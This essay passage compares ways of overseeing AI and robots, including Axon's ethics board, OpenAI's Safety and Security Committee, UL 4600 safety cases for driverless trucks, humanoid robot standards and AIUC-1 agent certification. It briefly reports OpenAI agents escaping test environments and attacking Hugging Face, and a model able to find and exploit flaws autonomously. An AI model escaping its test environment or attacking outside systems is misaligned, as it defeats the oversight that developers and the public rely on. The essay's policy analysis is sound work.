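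Axon's advisers had no influence over other companies, and Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas firm, has since taken up the idea of defending schools with drones. Its remotely piloted drones can dazzle an attacker, fire powdered bullets or ram him. The firm was installing them in three Florida schools in early 2026, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026).

Axon replaced its board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents led it when The Markup investigated in 2023. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. The council still exists, and Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists it as a source of advice to the directors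 on new technology.

### Persuasion, dissent and resignation

Private persuasion worked at Axon for a time. The members who resigned credit the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The Markup also attributes the company's ban on facial recognition in body cameras to the board's work. The board could not have forced Axon to make these changes. But Axon had rejected advice on other occasions, and the armed drone mattered a great deal to its chief executive, Smith. He had described such a weapon in a book in 2019, two years before the board heard of Project ION.

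Advisers who fail to persuade executives can sometimes address the public instead. Axon's board published reports under its own name, including one in October 2019 that called for industry-wide regulation of automated licence-plate readers, according to Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*. Legislators and rival companies can use such a report even if the company being advised ignores it. But advisers usually need the company's permission to publish. Axon had agreed to a full public report on the Project ION decision, but the board had only begun writing it when the company made its announcement.

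That leaves resignation, which an adviser can use only once. The threat of resignation may make executives more careful for years, but advisers who resign no longer see confidential plans, and the company chooses their successors. At Axon, the nine resignations were followed by a pause, but also by a new council that tells the public far less than the old board did.

A resignation also puts little pressure on a company unless outsiders learn the reason for it. Axon's advisers had signed agreements not to disclose information about unreleased products, and they could explain why they were leaving only because Axon had already announced the drones. If Axon had rejected their advice and carried on in secret, the same nine people could have resigned but could not have told the public what the product was. Advisers who want the threat of resignation to influence a company should therefore insist,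 before joining, on the right to give safety reasons for leaving. Unexplained departures are hard to interpret. Two of the seven people on Aurora's board in 2021 were no longer on it in 2025, probably for ordinary reasons, but an outsider could not have told whether they left over safety.

Some of Axon's former advisers doubt that any of this is enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was among the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop", because ethical advice is not binding. Max Isaacs, a Policing Project lawyer who worked with the board, objected to relying on companies to set up such boards at all.

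It is difficult to say how often they are right, because companies rarely publish the advice they receive. To outsiders, a board that talked its company out of a dangerous launch would look much like a board that the company ignored. Mass resignations make the news, so the best-known cases probably make advisory boards look worse than they are. Aurora could improve the evidence without giving up any control by publishing each year what its advisers recommended and what it did in response.

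## The case for a board committee that can delay a launch

Axon's advisers could argue, publish and resign, but they could not stop their chief executive from announcing a product they had never reviewed. Supporters of oversight committees expect advice to fail this way under commercial pressure. A company can easily heed a safety concern when doing so barely affects its business, but not when a rival is about to launch or investors are waiting. Supporters therefore want the company's legal structure to give its directors the power to stop a release.

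Directors also have a right to confidential information that advisers have to negotiate for, and they don't need to resign for an objection to have an effect. But they may share the company's interest in launching. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main attempt to address this problem.

### From advice to authority

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he was back within days. Helen Toner, one of those directors, has said that he misled the board several times about safety procedures, according to Quartz. Directors can't oversee what executives don't tell them. Dismissing a chief executive is also too drastic a step for a dispute about one product, whereas a committee with the power to delay a single model's launch can use it more often.

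OpenAI's board set up the committee in May 2024, just after the departure of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's team on controlling AI that might threaten humanity, known as Superalignment. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). Former directors and an employee later testified that they had also raised concerns about safety processes as the company became more commercial, Courthouse News reported.

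At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors on the committee, and OpenAI also appointed five senior employees to it, including the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Many of its members were therefore reviewing their own work.

That changed in September 2024, after the committee spent 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, took the chair. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns, but it held this authority "along with the full board". The following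 February, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the authority as the committee's own.

### The agreements with two attorneys general

The committee's powers originally came from a decision by OpenAI's own board, which could have reversed it. Two state governments made a reversal harder when they reviewed the company's restructuring.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, pressed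 OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. The company revised its plan, and in October 2025 both officials let it go ahead on conditions.

OpenAI now consists of two main entities, each with its own board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a type of business that must consider society as well as its shareholders. The board of such a company normally decides how to weigh the two, as a scholar of nonprofits explains in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. On questions of safety and security, however, the agreements allow the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not what investors stand to gain. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people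 at most work) benefits all of humanity.

This rule is hard to enforce because it concerns directors' reasons. A director who wants to launch a model for its revenue can always argue, perhaps sincerely, that the launch will benefit humanity. It therefore matters who makes the decision, as well as what they may consider.

The committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. Someone who sits on both boards has to promote the business as well as judge its risks, while the chair only has to judge the risks. Kolter, the chair, can still follow the company's plans because he may attend all of its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

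The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes.

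Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The agreements' main practical effect is that OpenAI can no longer take those powers away quietly. Axon's operating principles also required the company to consult its board on new products, but no public official had both a copy of that promise and the right to sue Axon over it.

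### What the committee reviews

OpenAI's executives brief the committee on the results of safety evaluations before a major release. For o1, which the company launched in September 2024, the committee reviewed both the results and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge the model fit for release. The committee also receives reports on how models behave after launch. Kolter told O'Brien that its concerns range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health.

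OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much material a single release can produce. It runs to more than 70 pages and covers attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, deception of users, unintended communication between agents, and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research contributed outside evaluations. Directors with other jobs can hardly check all of this themselves, so they depend on the people who summarise it.

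OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, the internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for assessing how a model could cause severe harm, whether it has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and the committee oversees the result. The committee therefore gives a second opinion on a judgement that employees have already made using the company's own criteria.

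The committee's power to demand more than those criteria require is most useful when they are out of date, as they were in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. It specified no safeguards for models at the highest capability level, "Critical", because the company intended to add them before any model reached that level. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was still rewriting the document. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

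OpenAI had paused some of its training and was adding safeguards such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards when it should have been following a standard written in advance. The committee could learn from the old framework that Astra was dangerous, but not which safeguards would be enough, so it had to use its own judgement. Kolter, a specialist in AI safety, and Nakasone, who once led US Cyber Command, were well qualified to do that.

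The committee may also be needed to make OpenAI follow its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each breach of the newer framework, but Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI works with outside testers under the Preparedness Framework, but under the newer one it only "may" seek their input. The newer framework also applies mostly to models released to the public, while the older one covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. If OpenAI fell short of the Preparedness Framework's stricter promises, the committee would be better placed than a regulator to object.

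### Two formal delays

For two years, the public had no evidence that the committee had ever used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In May 2026 he testified in court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. According to the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information or more data before its final review had also led to delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

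None of the self-driving companies' advisory boards has left comparable evidence. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. Executives can launch without giving an advisory board the data it asks for, but they have a reason to supply the data before launch if the request comes from a committee whose approval they need.

In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not name the models or say how long the delays lasted or what the company fixed in the meantime. Either delay could have been a two-day wait for a missing document or three months spent repairing a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because executives may respect the committee or it may have asked only for delays that barely inconvenienced them. The two delays do not include OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety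 concerns* (2026), because that decision came after the testimony.

### Staff, scope and overlapping boards

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the agreements a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. Ten months later, it accepted that the committee had the power to halt releases but doubted that the committee was equipped to use that power well.

The campaign's most practical complaint is about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had no chief executive, and it made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for its charitable grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If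 the directors see it that way, they may not expect the committee to do much checking of its own.

The foundation could give the committee its own analysts, so that executives would no longer be its main source of information about their own work. Even three or four analysts who worked only for the committee could read the full test results and question the engineers who produced them. Under the California agreement, the company must supply the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

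Outsiders also don't know how far the committee's authority extends. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or the board resolution that defines the committee's role, and it has not explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Releasing a new chatbot presumably counts, but it is less clear whether the committee has a say in a Pentagon contract or a risky test of a model that isn't ready for release. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier escapes from test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The power to delay a release does little to prevent harm during testing if the committee doesn't know about the test.

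The remaining criticism concerns the directors' loyalties. When the campaign wrote its update, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and the campaign counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, adds that he held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. These ties don't show that any director put money before safety, but under the California agreement, the company's own board decides which of its directors count as independent.

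OpenAI answered part of this criticism on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. He is the second director who sits only on the foundation's board, and the agreements required OpenAI to have two by late October. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He remains a government adviser, but in that role he won't work on matters involving OpenAI or on any evaluation of models. If the four earlier members have all stayed, three of the committee's five members are still directors of the company and could outvote the other two.

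In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly, but he does not vouch for the company. He wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

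The committee has given outsiders little to verify. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer a question from the news site TechCrunch about his view of its approach to safety. OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission, but it had not done so by the September update from the campaign Not For Private Gain, weeks before the first anniversary of the agreements. The campaign wants the report to explain when and why the committee delayed models, what staff the committee has and how it learned of incidents. The agreement does not require any of this, so OpenAI could meet its obligation with a report that hardly mentions the committee. It could publish a short account of each delay after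 the model's release without revealing many secrets.

The committee may soon face more commercial pressure. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier, and delaying a launch could then move its share price within hours. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the foundation's control and the committee's contractual rights will continue after the sale.

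### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, lets outsiders choose some of the company's directors. Under the original plan, the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board. They do not approve individual releases. The first five trustees, including Christiano, had no financial stake in the company, and trustees were to elect their own successors.

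Such trustees are further from the business than most members of OpenAI's committee, but their power takes longer to have an effect. A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous cannot hold it back, and can only help choose directors who might. Over several years this could make a board more cautious, but it helps little in the week before a launch unless the directors already in place are willing to act.

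The two arrangements also depend on different people to keep them in place. Under the trust's 2023 terms, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, so investors who lost patience with it could weaken it. At OpenAI, the foundation must notify the attorneys general before changing the committee's authority, and California's attorney general has already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A company could combine the two designs by letting trustees with no financial stake appoint the members of a committee that can stop a launch.

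## The case for engineering standards for vehicles and robots

When OpenAI's written criteria went out of date, its Safety and Security Committee had to rely on its members' judgement, which outsiders could not check. For a machine that moves among people, many safety engineers would rather have an assessor compare it with a published standard and name any clause it fails to meet. The developer then knows what to fix, and another assessor can check the finding.

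Most of these standards are voluntary. Committees of experts from industry, universities, insurers and governments write them. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, told a robotics conference that standards are not law, but that companies have little choice but to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification.

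### Faulty parts and faulty decisions

The main safety standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a brake sensor that stops working. Engineers list the hazards, then rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out two difficulties: the method implicitly treats a car as safe if it does exactly what its designers intended, and a driverless car has nobody to control a fault.

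A driverless car can also crash with every part in working order. One robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus because its software was tracking the front half and ignoring the back half. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers such failures, which come from gaps in what the designers specified or limits in what the sensors and software can do. Engineers search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to shrink the set of dangerous situations they haven't thought of. Aurora, the self-driving truck company, gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might be carrying windmill blades.

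UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), covers the whole operation, including maintenance, data networks and remote support. It counts damage to property and the environment as well as injuries. It also strongly recommends that developers add up the risks from all hazards, whereas carmakers usually judge hazards one at a time. For example, a hundred separate hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash on a given trip, together create about a one-in-10,000 chance of a crash.

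Above all, UL 4600 requires the developer to tie its evidence together in a safety case.

### A safety case for a driverless truck

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop the standard, reduce a safety case to three questions. The developer answers "What does safe mean?" with claims, "Why do we think it's safe?" with arguments and "Where's the data?" with evidence. Aurora, which runs a service between Dallas and Houston, has published an outline of its safety case that shows how these parts fit together.

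The top claim is that the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, but only for a particular use under particular conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. At launch, Aurora's domain was the route between its terminals in south Dallas and north Houston, at up to 75 miles an hour and in sustained winds of up to 25 miles an hour. It excluded icy roads.

Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so Aurora divides it into five narrower claims: the truck drives proficiently, it fails safely, the company keeps improving it, it can withstand attacks and other incidents, and the company itself is trustworthy. Engineers then subdivide each claim until the parts are narrow enough to test.

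One narrow claim might be that the truck will avoid a person lying in its lane. The first evidence would be that its sensors have enough range. Aurora's long-range lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect objects more than 450 metres away, which a truck travelling at 65 miles an hour covers in about 15 seconds. The software must also recognise a shape on the road as a person. Aurora had never encountered anyone lying in a lane on a public road, so it staged the scene on closed tracks, with bodies parallel, perpendicular and diagonal to the lane.

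The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, and an assessor can often find the weakness there. A truck's success on a test track is good evidence of how it will perform on a motorway only if the tests covered the motorway's light, weather and traffic. If they did not, the developer needs more tests or a narrower claim.

Every claim also rests on assumptions. Aurora handles ice by keeping its trucks off icy roads, so the case assumes someone will notice the ice in time. It also assumes the lenses stay clean enough to see through. Aurora supports that assumption with nozzles that blast dirt away and software that slows the truck or pulls it over if cleaning fails.

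When a test result satisfies a requirement, Aurora records it as evidence and closes the claim. When a test fails, the senior managers on its Safety Review Board can have the problem fixed, reduce the risk or accept it. An outside assessor could usefully start with the accepted risks, because in those cases the company went ahead even though the evidence fell short. Aurora launched its driverless service in spring 2025 after closing its whole safety case, according to *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* (Awan, 2025).

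A closed case can later become invalid. New software, a different sensor or an extra route can each undermine part of the argument, and Aurora's release process includes checking that the case still holds after such changes. The case also lapses if an assumption turns out to be false. Suppose it assumes that a truck will have to stop on the hard shoulder once in 10,000 miles, but the fleet's records show one stop every 2,000 miles. The trucks are then exposed to passing traffic five times as often as the developer calculated. Even if nobody has been hurt, the developer should redo that part of the case before sending out more trucks.

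Developers use safety performance indicators to watch for such changes. Aurora gives hard braking as an example. A single hard stop may be good driving, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed and engineers should investigate.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 was 281 pages long when it was published. Each clause sets a requirement and lists prompts, which range from mandatory to recommended. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, calls the standard a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. Developers need to address only the prompts that are relevant to their vehicle.

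*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a draft of the standard under which a developer who claims that its vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably must report how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there. An assessor can fault a developer who leaves out either rate. But the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. If the vehicle misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the assessor has to judge whether the developer's argument justifies that figure, and two competent assessors might disagree.

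Under UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the developer audits itself first, and then an independent assessor reviews the safety case, mainly to decide whether it is reasonably complete and well formed. The first edition allowed this assessor to be one of the developer's own employees, although Koopman encouraged companies to use an outside firm. Passing earned no special certificate, and a company did not have to announce it; Koopman said only "the people in the room" know about it.

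UL revised UL 4600's rules on external and independent assessment in 2022. The third edition added driverless trucks in 2023 and kept both self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

The 31 experts who approved the first edition included people from Uber, Aurora, Argo AI and Nissan, as well as an insurer, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Developers know best where their machines go wrong, so a panel without them would probably have written a worse list of hazards. But developers also benefit from a standard that lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

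### Outside audits of Aurora and Waymo

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited parts of two self-driving companies. Aurora announced its audit in July 2024. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, later reported a review of its work with emergency services (Waymo, 2024) and audits of its safety case programme and remote assistance (Waymo, 2025).

| Company and date | What TÜV SÜD examined | What it used as a benchmark |
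|---|---|---|
| Aurora, July 2024 | How the company makes safety decisions and handles concerns | Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group |
| Waymo, December 2024 | The programme for dealing with emergency responders | Industry best practices |
| Waymo, November 2025 | How the company builds and manages its safety case | AVSC guidance and ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance arguments |
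| Waymo, November 2025 | Training and practice of the staff who advise cars remotely | AVSC guidance |

Besides reading policies, the auditors interviewed Aurora's chief executive and several Waymo employees, and spent more than one day watching Waymo's remote assistance staff at work. According to Aurora, they also found that the company acted on feedback from its Safety Advisory Board. This is some evidence that the advisers had influence, although Aurora did not say what they had recommended.

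All four audits examined how the companies work. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo has a sound procedure for making claims, finding evidence and keeping the safety case up to date, which is different from confirming that the evidence shows the cars are safe. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, accurately described the purpose as verifying "our methods and processes". A passenger who reads only the headline could easily believe that an outside firm had approved the cars' driving.

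Neither Aurora's announcement nor Waymo's from 2025 mentions UL 4600 or any shortcoming that the auditors found. Aurora has checked its conformity with several other voluntary standards, but only internally. The public therefore knows that the two companies met some of the industry's own guidance, but must rely on the companies' own statements for most of the rest.

### Why road testing cannot settle the matter

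Judging a vehicle by its driving record alone, without the paperwork, works well for common failures but takes far too long for deaths, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a truck has the same small chance, p, of causing a death on every mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

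(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If it were any higher, a run of 100 successes would happen less than one time in twenty.

On American roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless truck does no worse, a developer would need 300 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred trucks driving nonstop at 65 miles an hour would take more than five years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles.

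A truck twice as safe as the average human driver would often fail this test. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 300 million miles, with only about a 22 per cent chance of causing none.

Aurora's trucks had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver when the company launched its service, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Aurora Begins Commercial Driverless Trucking in Texas*. That distance is only enough to rule out a rate higher than one fatal crash every 400 miles under the 3/n rule. Aurora had driven much further with human operators on board, but an operator who takes over in time prevents the crash that the company needs to count. Aurora can replay these takeovers in simulation to estimate what the truck would have done.

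The calculation also understates the testing a developer would need, because it assumes that the vehicle stays the same for all 300 million miles, whereas developers change their software constantly. A large fleet can eventually drive that far, but only long after the launch that the evidence was supposed to justify.

The same rule applies to robots. If Tau Robotics' home cleaners completed 1,000 visits without injuring anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 visits. At the 1,000 visits a week the company hopes to reach, that would be three injuries a week.

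Developers therefore combine road miles with other evidence. Aurora looked at fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022, and found 29 in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. It recreated these in simulation and concluded that its system would have prevented every one. This is useful evidence that the truck avoids the mistakes people make, but it reveals little about mistakes that only a machine would make, such as seeing the front half of a bus and overlooking the back.

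Waiting for certainty can also cause harm. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, which argued that holding back driverless cars until they are almost perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over many years. This is a reason to accept a safety case built from mixed evidence, provided the case establishes that the cars are safer than human drivers.

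### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Driverless vehicles at least have a finished standard. The makers of walking robots are still waiting for the one that would suit them best.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | In force, revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | In force |
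| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes | 2014 edition in force, replacement awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that have to balance | Draft, planned for May 2028 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Early draft |

Current standards leave a gap for humanoid robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, that ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial workplaces. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill the gap. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Franklin considers three years a fast schedule.

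An emergency stop that is safe on a conventional factory robot can be dangerous on a humanoid. When a worker presses the stop button on a factory robot, the motors lose power and the arm stops. Designers can treat "no power" as the safe state because the robot's base is bolted to the floor. A humanoid has to adjust its balance constantly to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

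A better response is for the robot to kneel or lie down first, as Tau's cleaner does in its safety mode. But that takes time and requires working motors, sensors and balance software. If a fault in one of these caused the emergency, the robot may be unable to kneel or lie down. The designer therefore has to show that enough of the robot will keep working after a fault. Aurora had to solve a similar problem for its trucks, which stay upright without power but are a hazard if they simply stop in a motorway lane. The trucks have backup steering, braking and power so that they can still pull over.

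A fixed arm is much easier to certify than a walking robot. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that SGS, an inspection company, had certified its robot arm to ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety parts of control systems. The arm can move at up to ten metres a second without a fence around it. SGS could check the arm against existing clauses, but there is no finished ISO standard written for walking factory robots.

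The new industrial standard doesn't cover homes, so a robot like Tau's would come under ISO 13482. The replacement for its 2014 edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. It was still unpublished in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). *Robots humanoïdes* also notes that the applicable standard depends on how a buyer uses the robot. A humanoid that stacked boxes in a closed warehouse by day and cleaned a hotel lobby at night could need to meet two standards.

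Rules are also harder to write for homes than for factories. Factory operators can train workers and keep the public out, but a home may contain toddlers, pets and toys on the stairs. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most existing robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable when standing still, and they don't account for how humanoids move.

Companies are unlikely to wait for the ISO standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, a period that ends about a month before ISO plans to publish. The European Union's new machinery rules take effect earlier, in January 2027. China, whose companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July, has proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China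 proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The proposals include a system for grading what humanoids can do.

### Can a company conform and still be unsafe?

Critics of this approach object that a company can follow a good process and still build a dangerous machine. UL 4600 is especially open to this objection because whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. One developer might promise fewer deaths than the average driver causes, another might promise fewer than a sober, attentive driver causes, and both could conform. The people who write the case also usually want the launch to go ahead, so it is tempting for them to collect supporting evidence and not look for evidence against it. There is little research on whether machines built to such standards have fewer accidents.

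UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) concedes much of this, describing its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. Koopman, who helped write the standard, has said that an acceptably safe vehicle will still have some crashes. Nat Beuse, then Uber's head of safety, warned against treating the standard as a stamp of approval.

Supporters of these standards argue that writing down the case for a system's safety makes mistakes easier to find. The computer scientist John Rushby notes that the committee behind an ordinary standard must also have reasons for thinking that compliance makes a system safe, but usually doesn't record them. A safety case records these reasons, so an assessor can challenge them. After launch, the performance indicators test the argument against experience.

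This is a good reason for companies to write safety cases and for assessors to read them. It gives the public much less reason for confidence, because outsiders rarely see the full case or the assessor's objections. A developer could publish both, with trade secrets removed, and say which risks it accepted.

Publication would not help with hazards that nobody has thought of. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, which protected the people nearby but could delay a fire engine on its way to someone else. Koopman and Widen argue that existing definitions of safety, including the one in UL 4600, only partly cover such harms, and they propose broader ones. Standards improve as people learn from incidents like these, so they least help the first company to put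 a new kind of machine on the street.

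## The case for certifying and insuring AI agents

Makers of vehicles and robots often follow voluntary standards because their customers insist. Supporters of certifying AI agents want to apply the same pressure to software that spends money and handles customers' data. They argue that relying on the companies that lose money when an agent fails will produce better checks than relying on a developer's promises or waiting years for a law. Buyers can refuse an agent without a certificate, and insurers can charge more for a risky one.

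Insurance premiums could change how a company behaves. Suppose an insurer estimates that a retailer's agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. The expected loss is $20,000, so the insurer has to charge more than that. If a daily cap on refunds would halve the chance, the insurer can take about $10,000 off the premium, which gives the retailer a reason to install the cap even though no law requires one. Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, claiming that an agent that cannot be insured cannot be deployed.

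Neely was writing about the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that had just raised $40 million to combine certification with insurance. One founder, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic. The other, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, which researches AI safety, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. The company launched its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025.

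### Management systems and guidance

Buyers could already ask about several other documents, but none of them alone shows how an agent behaves.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. Auditors from an accredited firm first review the system's design and then check how well it works in practice, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years. A company with regular risk meetings and excellent records could earn it even if the company's agent approved improper refunds whenever customers repeated their requests.

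NIST, the US standards agency, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which advises organisations on finding and managing risks. Organisations can't earn a certificate for following it, as the security executive Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes top-ten lists of the risks of language models and agents. Developers can use these lists to plan tests, but the lists don't show buyers whether a developer ran any tests or what the results were. AIUC-1 draws on these sources and adds an audit and tests of the agent itself.

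### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six categories. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes the release's requirements and controls. AIUC filed it with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators.

| Category | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
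| Security | 10 | Detect messages that try to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools without authority |
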